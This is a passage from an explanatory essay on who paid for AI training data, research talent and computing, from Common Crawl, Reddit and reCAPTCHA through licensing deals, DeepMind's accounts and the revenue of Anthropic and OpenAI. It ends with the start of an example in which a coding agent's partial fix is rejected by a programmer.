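Common Crawl's funding came indirectly from advertising. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, had co-founded the company that developed AdSense, software that chooses advertisements to match the content of a web page. Google bought that company in 2003 for $102 million. Elbaz left Google in 2007 and founded Common Crawl the same year to give smaller organisations data similar to Google's. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, quotes his worry that Google's data could make it "a monopoly of innovation". Tax filings show that Elbaz's foundation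 gave Common Crawl about $4 million up to 2022. The only other donor in those years was Microsoft, which gave $155,000.

Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens collected for GPT-3 but about 60% of the text it was trained on, because OpenAI repeated the smaller, more carefully chosen sources more often.

Developers have to filter menus and error messages out of the raw pages. One common rule keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. Another method is to train a small program on writing the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia, and discard pages that differ too much from it.

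Newspaper subscribers also paid for some of this text. Many news sites send the whole article to a reader's browser and then run code that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's software doesn't run that code, so its archive contains millions of articles from newspapers and magazines that charge for access, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

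Common Crawl, the charity that copied web text used to train GPT-3, was much easier to replace than the text itself. Baack writes that GPT-3 would not have been possible without Common Crawl, but that seems too strong for OpenAI, which had already collected its own web pages for GPT-2 and could have done so again, given more time. Google, Microsoft and Meta run their own crawlers. But universities and small companies had no such alternative, because copying a billion pages is a large project in itself.

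### Reddit votes and GitHub code

To train GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI wanted web pages that people had found worth reading. It collected pages linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from other users' votes. This produced about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, without anyone at OpenAI having to judge each page. Reddit collects votes to decide which posts to show, and advertising covers most of its costs.

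Reddit votes later helped select pages that Reddit users had never linked to. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, treated pages with at least three upvotes as examples of good writing, trained a filter on them, and used it to pick similar pages from Common Crawl. Neither Reddit's users nor its advertisers had intended the votes to set a standard for good English. Baack objects that Reddit's users are too alike to set a general standard, and that some belong to toxic communities.

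GitHub's hosting business also produced training data, in this case code. The company stores public projects for free and charges businesses for private storage and extra tools. Microsoft bought it in 2018 for $7.5 billion. In 2020 OpenAI copied Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering. It trained a version of GPT-3 further on this code and called it Codex. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems on its first try, while GPT-3 solved none. The first version of Copilot, GitHub's paid programming assistant, ran on Codex.

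It is hard to say who paid for the code. Volunteers wrote some of it in their spare time, and software companies paid staff to work on public projects that their products relied on. GitHub's business customers paid for the storage. Programmers also had a reason to publish their code, because other people would find and fix their mistakes.

### YouTube and reCAPTCHA

What people filmed for YouTube affected what Google's cat-recognising network could recognise. According to Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, the researchers thought to look for cats because body parts and pets were the most common objects in the YouTube pictures used for training. The network's best unit for spotting faces was right 81.7% of the time. When the researchers removed every training image in which a face detector found a face, the best result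 fell to 72.5%, not far above the 64.8% they would have got by always answering "no face".

Video also supplied speech. In 2022 OpenAI trained Whisper, which turns speech into text, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already had transcripts. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI then used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos as training text for GPT-4, although YouTube's terms forbid automated copying. Advertising revenue had paid for storing those videos, and many of their creators had received a share of it.

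reCAPTCHA collected data from people who only wanted to get past a security check. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University launched it in 2007, and Google bought it two years later. A visitor to a website had to type two distorted words to prove they were human. The system knew the first word. The second came from a scanned book or newspaper that software had failed to read. If the visitor typed the known word correctly, the system treated the other answer as probably right and compared it with other visitors' answers.

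People deciphered about 440 million words in the first year. Even if each word took five seconds and needed only one person, that would be more than 600,000 hours of unpaid typing. Website owners accepted the system because it kept out spam. Google later showed visitors house numbers from its Street View photographs and used the answers to improve its maps and build datasets for machine learning.

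### Text from volunteers, parliaments and laboratories

Some of the most useful training data came from projects without paying customers. Volunteers write Wikipedia, and donations pay for most of its costs. It made up only 0.6% of the tokens OpenAI collected for GPT-3, but OpenAI valued it enough to repeat it several times, which raised its share of the training text to 3%. Other developers have used Wikipedia as the example of good writing when filtering other text. Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of old books, and arXiv, a free archive of scientific papers, are also common sources.

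Machine translation began to learn from data before the web existed. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers trained a translation system on the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which the law required in both English and French. Researchers later used the European Parliament's proceedings to train systems for many more languages. In biology, DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins on a public archive of about 170,000 known structures, most of which scientists had worked out with public or charitable money.

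Commercial websites supplied most of the training data by volume, but they contributed less than their share of the volume implies, because developers used public and volunteer sources more heavily than the size of those sources would suggest. For proteins, no commercial by-product could have replaced the public and volunteer sources.

### Where data is plentiful and where it is scarce

The web has the most material on subjects that people sell, search for or argue about. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, sorted the million most visited websites by content. Shopping was the largest category, at 18.6%, and half of the pages were mainly in English. A sample from Common Crawl had a similar mix, but with less pornography and more German. Hindi has roughly 600 million speakers but accounts for about 0.2% of Common Crawl's pages,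 so the number of people who speak a language is a poor predictor of how much text in it is available for training.

Developers often depend on religious texts for training data in the smallest languages. In 2023 Meta trained speech software on recordings of the New Testament in more than 1,100 languages. Missionary groups had made the recordings for other purposes, and few businesses would have paid for them.

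Physical work leaves hardly any record. A plumber who tightens a valve feels when to stop, but nobody writes down the force, and a video doesn't show it, so robotics laboratories have to produce this data deliberately. When dozens of them pooled their recordings in 2023, the total was a little over a million robot movements.

Office work produces plenty of records, but companies keep them private. The best-known public collection of business email, about 500,000 messages, exists because a US regulator published it while investigating Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Even a complete archive would leave a lot out. An email can record that a manager chose one supplier over another without mentioning the phone call that made the manager distrust the rejected one. AI companies now pay experts to create some of this missing material.

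### Websites start refusing

A **crawler** is a program that copies web pages automatically. Website owners can list the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt, but obeying the file is voluntary. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its training crawler, GPTBot, would obey it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by September 2025, 10.6% of the top million sites and 25.2% of the top thousand disallowed GPTBot entirely. In September 2026, Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reported that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey the file. Zyte sells tools for copying websites, and it may have counted differently, so the rise could be smaller than it looks.

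Whether a site refuses AI crawlers depends largely on how it earns money. A newspaper loses money if people get its facts from a chatbot instead of reading its pages, while a shop may welcome a chatbot recommending its products. In 2025, 34.2% of news outlets refused GPTBot, compared with 4% of shopping sites. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, checked 569 start-ups that mostly sell to other businesses and found that 3.2% blocked any training crawler. Their company sells measurements of how visible a business is in AI answers, which is a possible conflict of interest, but anyone can check a site's robots.txt file.

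Refusals affect some kinds of text more than others. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of 14,000 websites, found that new restrictions in a single year had closed at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used filtered copy of Common Crawl. Among C4's most important and best-maintained sources, the figure was at least 28%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, another filtered collection, and found that the share of text from news outlets with a strong record of accuracy fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. However, the share of text that scored well for educational quality rose slightly. Developers still have their old copies, so a refusal mainly cuts off new writing.

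Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, can block crawlers instead of just asking them to stay away. In July 2026 it announced that from 15 September it would, by default, block training crawlers from pages with advertisements on new customers' sites. Advertising had made the text on such pages free to copy, but Lee and Becker reason in *Your site, your rules* that an advertisement is a sign the owner wanted a person to see the page.

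Some search engines use one crawler for both search and AI, so a site that blocks it may disappear from search results. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear estimate in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that this lets Google reach about twice as much information as other leading AI companies. On the day the new default was due, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced controls, worked out with Apple, Google and Microsoft, that let sites stay in search results while refusing AI training.

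Weiss and colleagues also report that human visits to websites have fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it benefits from alarming figures, and this one describes the worst cases. But if people read AI answers instead of websites, advertisers will pay for less new writing, and there will be less text to train future models on.

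### Licences and lawsuits

Developers have begun paying for material they used to take without paying. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (September 2026) covered a count of 99 such agreements. The first price below comes from a trade site's list, Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), and Reuters reported the Reddit price in 2024. The other three are in Tobitt (2026), *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*. Most of these prices are press estimates that the companies have not confirmed.

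| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| Publisher of the Times of India | OpenAI | About $5 million a year |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3 million a year |

These sums are small for the buyers. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's capital spending came to about $50 million every three hours. The money also goes to relatively few sellers. OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, according to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*. The owner of a small gardening site usually gets nothing, though the site's pages may be in the same training data.

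AI companies are still signing new agreements with publishers. In November 2026, Anthropic signed with the Associated Press, the first time it had paid a news publisher (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). Later that month, Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and the New Yorker, licensed its work to Meta for several years (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*).

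But in these contracts, publishers increasingly sell the right to look up an article and use it in an answer, rather than the right to train on it. Under a collective licence that Yahoo was the first to sign, payment depends on how much of the content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes a similar scheme, still in testing, in which AI companies report what they use and Cloudflare collects the money. Licence fees are therefore a poor measure of what training text is worth.

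Courts have come closer to deciding what AI companies owe for past training. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic did not need authors' permission to train on books it had bought and scanned. He counted this as fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but did not extend the exception to the millions of pirated books Anthropic had downloaded and kept. Two days later another judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their sales, but he added that training on protected work without permission would often be illegal. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics its models had memorised. Taylor Wessing's *AI and Copyright Case Tracker* lists a book publisher's case in the same city as pending.

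Lawsuits can also end in licences. The Brazilian newspaper Folha dropped its case against OpenAI when the two signed an agreement, Tobitt reports. More than 30 American newspaper companies, which together publish 400 local titles, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 titles. If a typical book has 100,000 words, that is 3 cents a word. This is not the going rate for training, because the payment was for piracy and a lawful second-hand copy would have cost a few dollars. At 3 cents a word, though, the 300 billion words of web text collected for GPT-3 would have cost $9 billion. Anthropic has raised many times that sum from investors, but a university or a new company could not pay it.

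## Researchers: how technology profits drew talent from universities

Universities could not match technology companies' chips or data, and they soon had trouble keeping their researchers too. In 2012 many leading neural network specialists were still academics. Over the next few years companies hired many of them, often using advertising profits.

A good idea is worth more to a company that can use it billions of times a day. In 2013, a 0.1% increase in Google's advertising income was worth about $50 million, so a researcher responsible for a tenth of that increase would have been worth about $5 million a year to the company. A university employing the same person might have gained a paper and a grant, but it had no ads to sell and would normally have published the idea for anyone to use.

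Companies also offered better working conditions. In The Economist's 2016 article *Million-Dollar Babies*, Andrew Ng, who had left full-time teaching at Stanford and was running AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu, named computing power and large datasets as the main attractions. Researchers at companies could also stop worrying about their next grant. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) cites an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, cost $35 million. By comparison, Carnegie Mellon University's whole robotics laboratory had an annual budget of $90 million.

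In 2015 Uber also hired 40 of the 140 staff at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Centre to work on self-driving cars, after promising to fund research there. Uber was losing money at the time, so its investors paid for these hires.

### The auction of DNNresearch

Soon after AlexNet's success in 2012, Baidu offered Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever $12 million for a few years' work. Metz (2021) reports in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* that Hinton then realised a technology company would pay much more to buy a business than to hire three academics. So he founded DNNresearch, which had three employees, no products and no plans to make any.

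Four companies bid for it that December: Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a little-known London start-up. Hinton ran the auction by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, where the field's main conference was taking place. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind, which could offer only its own shares, soon dropped out, and Microsoft quit at about $22 million. When the price reached $44 million, Hinton stopped the auction and chose Google, although Baidu was still bidding.

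Google paid nearly $15 million per person, but less in total than it could earn in a year from that 0.1% improvement in advertising. Hinton could probably have got a higher price, but he cared more about finding the right place for the research. Peter Norvig, Google's research director, told MIT Technology Review that the company had attracted Hinton by offering models "100 times bigger than anyone else's".

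Search advertising was the main business of both final bidders, so it clearly supplied the money for this purchase. But it had not paid for the research that made the three men valuable. Canadian public funds had supported Hinton's work for many years, including a long period when most researchers in the field thought neural networks were a dead end.

### DeepMind's purchase and accounts

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for £400 million. Investors had funded the company until then, and it had almost nothing to sell. Its founders reportedly got Google to promise that they could stay in London, that it would set up an ethics board, and that nobody would use their technology for military purposes.

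DeepMind remained a registered British company, so it had to publish accounts. The 2015 and 2016 figures in the table below come from Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017), though reports of the 2016 loss differ. The 2017 and 2018 figures come from Lanxon's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019), except for the 2017 staff costs, which come from eFinancialCareers (2019).

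The 2019 staff costs are from The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* (2020), and the other 2019 figures are from Thomson's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020). The 2020 figures are from ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, which mistakenly dates the staff costs to 2019. The figures for 2021 and 2022 are from DeepMind's *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* (2023), and those for the last two years are from its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

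| Year | Revenue, all from Alphabet companies | Staff and related costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | £44 million | – |
| 2016 | £40 million | £105 million | –£124 million |
| 2017 | £54 million | £200 million | –£302 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | £398 million | –£470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | £468 million | –£477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | £473 million | £44 million |
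| 2021 | £1,365 million | £969 million | £102 million |
| 2022 | £1,081 million | £595 million | £61 million |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | £826 million | £113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | £1,012 million | £174 million |

DeepMind lost almost £1.4 billion in the four years to 2019. Alphabet covered the losses with loans, which had reached £883 million by the end of 2018. In 2019, Google waived £1.1 billion ($1.5 billion) of DeepMind's debt. That debt had built up over several years, though people sometimes quote the $1.5 billion as Alphabet's spending on DeepMind in 2019.

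DeepMind now sells its research to other Alphabet companies for a fee that includes a profit margin, so its later profits do not mean that it had found outside customers. In 2024 its revenue was 19% higher than its administrative expenses. It has returned some of the money to Alphabet, including a £175 million dividend in 2023. Google still promises in writing each year to support the company for at least another 12 months.

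Staff and related costs came to about £5.1 billion over the ten years. In 2024 they made up 91% of administrative expenses, so most of the spending on chips and electricity to train Google's largest models must be in another company's accounts. The full cost of DeepMind's research is therefore higher than the table shows.

In 2019, DeepMind spent an average of roughly £470,000 on each of its approximately 1,000 employees, including items such as travel. OpenAI's 110 British staff cost nearly five times as much each on average in 2025, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). OpenAI was losing money that year, so whether it could pay this much depended on what investors expected it to earn later.

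### Meta's offers in 2025

By 2025 companies were making their most expensive hires from one another. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed developers that April, and Mark Zuckerberg responded by setting up a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In June Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, for a 49% stake. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead the new group.

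Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale and that these were not simple signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme, accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down half as much.

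These sums are easier to understand next to Meta's capital spending, which was about $72 billion in 2025. If one researcher made a tenth of what that money bought 1% more productive, the improvement would be worth about $72 million. But Meta had to make the offers before it knew whether anyone would find such an improvement.

The results so far have been disappointing for the price. Two recruits left for OpenAI within a month. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, and the next month Yann LeCun, who founded its research lab, announced plans to leave and start a company. The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, but Meta's models still trailed those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google late in the year.

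This kind of hiring moves researchers between companies and raises their pay, but does little to increase their number in the short run. It may still have been worthwhile for Meta, whose language models now also help it choose ads.

### Industry's share of AI research

The wider figures show how far the balance moved towards companies.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who joined companies | 21% in 2004 | Almost 70% in 2020 |
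| Papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 |
| The ten largest AI models, share made by companies | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |
| Best results on 20 standard tests, share involving a company | 62% before 2017 | 91% from 2020 |

Companies' share of papers grew much less than their share of large models. Even the 38% figure is high, because it includes papers with nine academic authors and one from Google. A paper can cost little to write, but few universities can afford the computing that a very large model needs. Measured by number of weights, as in the table, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones in 2021.

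According to Stanford University's AI Index, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024, up from about 60% the year before. Universities still produced more of the most highly cited papers.

A common comparison of spending is much less reliable. It is between the more than $340 billion that industry spent on AI worldwide in 2021 and the $1.5 billion that US government agencies outside defence allocated. The government figure covers one country and leaves out the Pentagon, which has funded AI since the field began. The industry figure must include much besides research, because Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft together reported only about $155 billion in research and development of all kinds that year. The industry figure is close to the market research firm IDC's estimate of worldwide sales of AI software, hardware and services.

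DeepMind is a fairer comparison. Its administrative expenses in 2021 were £1,254 million, or about $1.7 billion, nearly all for research. This one Alphabet subsidiary therefore spent slightly more than all those government agencies allocated to AI, though its staff costs were unusually high that year.

Ahmed and Wahed tried to measure how the growing need for computing affected different institutions. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some on AI and others on subjects such as software engineering. They treated AlexNet's success in 2012 as a natural experiment because it had surprised most of the field. They built an artificial comparison group from the non-AI conferences, weighted to match the AI conferences' earlier record, and used it to estimate how many papers each type of institution would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had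 not taken off.

| Institution | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Largest technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | –14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | –5 |

For comparison, the largest technology companies had averaged 23 papers per computer science conference a year. The best universities gained almost as much as the companies, partly by working with them, so industry did not simply displace universities. Universities lost ground if they had neither the computing power nor partners who could supply it. Ahmed and Wahed also compared the wording of papers and found that large companies wrote more about deep learning than either group of universities, which fits their explanation. But after 2012 companies also had more data and paid higher salaries, and the comparison cannot fully separate the effects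 of these from those of computing power.

### Whether companies narrowed the field

In *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. These researchers did less work on other methods, on AI's effects on society, and on uses in fields such as health. Companies had good reason to prefer methods that used the data and computing power they already owned.

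This pattern doesn't show that companies changed researchers' interests. Google hired Hinton for his decades of work on neural networks, so company researchers' interests may reflect whom the companies chose to hire. Academics who stayed at universities also took up deep learning, because it worked better than the alternatives on many problems. That looks more like technology push than demand pull. Companies probably still made the shift faster and more complete, because students interested in other methods could see that the jobs and computers were in deep learning.

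DeepMind is the best example of company money not always pushing researchers towards products. During its years of heavy losses, it worked on Go, the video game StarCraft and the shapes of proteins, none of which brought in significant revenue. It also did some work for Google, such as reducing the energy used by data centres and improving travel times in Google Maps. In November 2020 its AlphaFold program won the main competition in protein structure prediction, and in 2024 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

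The other half of that prize went to David Baker of the University of Washington, for designing new proteins. After seeing DeepMind outline its method, Baker's group built a program in 2021 that came close to AlphaFold's accuracy. Alphabet's money therefore seems to have brought the advance forward, perhaps by several years, but a university could follow quickly once it knew what to try.

DeepMind's freedom depended on Alphabet's managers, whose priorities changed after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. In its 2022 accounts, the British company DeepMind described its business as "the research and application of cutting edge machine learning" and its mission as solving intelligence to advance science. By the 2024 accounts, it described its business as "AI systems development" and no longer mentioned science in its mission.

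In August 2026 Google concentrated its AI leadership in California and moved Hassabis from DeepMind's chief executive to a strategic role as chairman, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO* (Nolan, 2026) links the change to low morale, departures and delayed models. Researchers who want more freedom than Google now allows can seek their own investors, as LeCun did after leaving Meta.

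## Selling AI itself: who pays now and how their money steers training

Investors back new AI companies because they expect people to buy AI itself, and many people and businesses already do. The most detailed public record of these customers comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The earlier figures below come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

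| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion |

Customers who pay for what they use, mostly by the token, brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the filing. Subscriptions brought in the other 21%. Anthropic sells no advertising.

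About 11,900 large customers, who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, provided 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. The remaining 40 million or so customers spent about $230 each. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

These figures show how customers pay but not what they use Claude for. Coding is probably the largest use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the whole company's rate at $14 billion that month, which would make Claude Code's share about 18%. That share excludes other companies' programming tools that run on Claude. VentureBeat reported in August 2025 that two of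 these, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

Coding brings in so much because an agent uses far more tokens than a conversation does. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens that its Opus 5.5 model reads and $20 per million that it writes. At those prices, a 500-token question with a 500-token answer costs 1.2 cents. A coding agent that reads 2 million tokens of a company's software, partly by rereading the same files, and writes 50,000 tokens of code and notes would cost $9, or 750 times as much. Discounts for rereading the same text would lower that bill, but the gap would still be large.

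Other office work brings in much less per person so far. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each employee who uses Claude through a company account but doesn't write code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

### OpenAI, Google and advertising in chatbots

OpenAI grew mainly by selling to individuals. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 70% of OpenAI's recurring revenue came from consumers, although only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid. Businesses have since become more important. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was earning $2 billion a month and that businesses provided more than 40% of its revenue.

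OpenAI and Anthropic still have quite different customers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026 and 5.4% would use Claude. Among businesses, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, according to data from the corporate card company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The data covers only companies that use Ramp's services, and it counts how many pay, regardless of how much they spend.

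Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so subscribers and investors cover the cost of serving them. In early 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to American users of the free version and of Go, its cheapest subscription. By March the ads were earning money at an annual rate of more than $100 million, around 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue at the time.

Each way of paying gives a developer different reasons to improve its models. When customers pay by the token, the developer earns more as they hand over more work. A company that sells subscriptions benefits from keeping its subscribers, but it loses $10 on one who pays $20 and uses $30 of computing. Advertisers pay for attention, especially from people who are about to buy something. If a free user sees 100 ads a month and advertisers pay $20 per thousand, that user brings in $2 a month, much less than the $9 coding task above. A company that depends on ads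 therefore has a strong reason to make short answers cheap and to do well on questions about shoes or holidays, but little reason to let a free user's agent work on a difficult problem for an hour.

Google reports its AI sales across several parts of its accounts and doesn't publish a separate figure for them. Businesses pay for Gemini models through its cloud division, individuals buy subscriptions, and advertisers pay to appear in AI Mode. Cloud revenue was roughly $30 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that includes storage, office software and the chips that Google rents to Anthropic, so adding it to Anthropic's revenue would count some money twice.

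### Revenue, run rates and promises

Many of the largest figures for AI sales are **run rates**, which estimate what a company would earn in a year if its recent sales continued. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage sales by 13 and monthly subscription income by 12, then adding the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes. For example, if usage sales were $5 billion in one 28-day period and subscriptions brought in $1 billion a month, the run rate would be $77 billion. If usage sales then fell by $1 billion in the next period, the run rate would fall by $13 billion, to $64 billion.

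Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Its actual revenue in the 12 months to September was about $35 billion.

Customers have committed to little future spending. At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of sales it had not yet recorded, less than one quarter's revenue. The company had signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. About $448 billion of that falls before 2031, an average of roughly $105 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

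Expected revenue can direct research through commitments like these. A company that has ordered chips for 2029 needs enough customers to use them that year, and demand from programmers may not be enough. Even if 30 million programmers each spent $200 a month on Anthropic's products, they would spend $72 billion a year. The company therefore has a reason to train models now for accountants and lawyers, who spend much less on AI than programmers do, and for users who have hardly begun to pay. Anthropic already runs a life sciences laboratory, though it has not reported any significant revenue from scientific research. About 950 Claude agents there searched biological data for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system.

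OpenAI's advertising forecasts show how far expected revenue can exceed actual revenue. Axios reported in April 2026 that the company had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from advertising that year and $100 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is about a thousand times the annual rate of advertising revenue OpenAI had announced in March. The forecast may turn out to be right, but until then managers and investors, rather than advertisers, decide how much research to devote to that market.

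### What investors, lenders and other businesses still pay

Customers covered 38% of OpenAI's costs in 2025. The company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts that a journalist obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI's computing and is one of its largest shareholders.

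Anthropic's costs in the first nine months of 2026 were similar, at about $34.5 billion, but its customers covered 96% of them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made an operating profit in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third, when it paid $5.0 billion for computing at short notice and recorded $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. These costs do not yet include most of the money it has promised for computing. Its share sale in November brought in about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported. Some of that went to existing shareholders, who are listed among the sellers in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

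Older businesses pay for many of the data centres. Fortune reported the following plans in October 2026.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | Main sources of income |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | Online shopping, cloud computing, advertising |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Advertising, cloud computing |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Business software, cloud computing |
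| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Advertising |

Together these plans total as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about 9% of that total. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall because chips last several years and buildings last decades, and the four companies also use their data centres for ads, shopping and ordinary cloud customers. Still, AI customers are paying for only part of this construction. The rest comes from profits on other products and, increasingly, from lenders and shareholders, as at Alphabet and Meta.

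Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing and resell its models. If Google invests $1 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Google's cloud, Google's cloud revenue rises by $1 billion before anyone outside the two companies has bought anything. These investments can also produce large paper gains. Rijo reports that in one quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from its stake in Anthropic than from its whole advertising business. But Amazon can't spend a rise in the value of its shares on chips until it sells the shares or borrows against them.

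### DeepSeek and the trading firm

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, began without customers or outside investors. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and paid for it through High-Flyer, an investment firm he had co-founded, which uses computer models to trade Chinese shares. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022.

Investment firms like High-Flyer typically keep a yearly fee and a share of any gains. In early 2025, the press reported that High-Flyer managed about $8 billion. If it charged 1% a year and kept a fifth of a 20% gain, it would earn $400 million. DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and chip purchases. Trading profits could therefore fund a laboratory that used its computing carefully, but not commitments on Anthropic's scale.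 By spring 2026, the press was reporting that DeepSeek was in talks with outside investors.

High-Flyer's clients wanted returns on their savings and had no reason to care whether a chatbot could solve equations. Liang chose the research, said curiosity was a large part of the motive, and made the models free to download. Trading supplied the money and some of the hardware, but there is little sign that it influenced what DeepSeek's language models learned to do.

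### From a failed task to a training task

Customers who buy AI directly have more influence, and coding shows how. Suppose a programmer at an airline asks an agent to fix a booking page that charges people twice if they click twice. The agent disables the button after the first click. The airline's server would still accept a second request, so people can still be charged twice when a phone with a bad connection resends the request. The programmer notices this and rejects the change.

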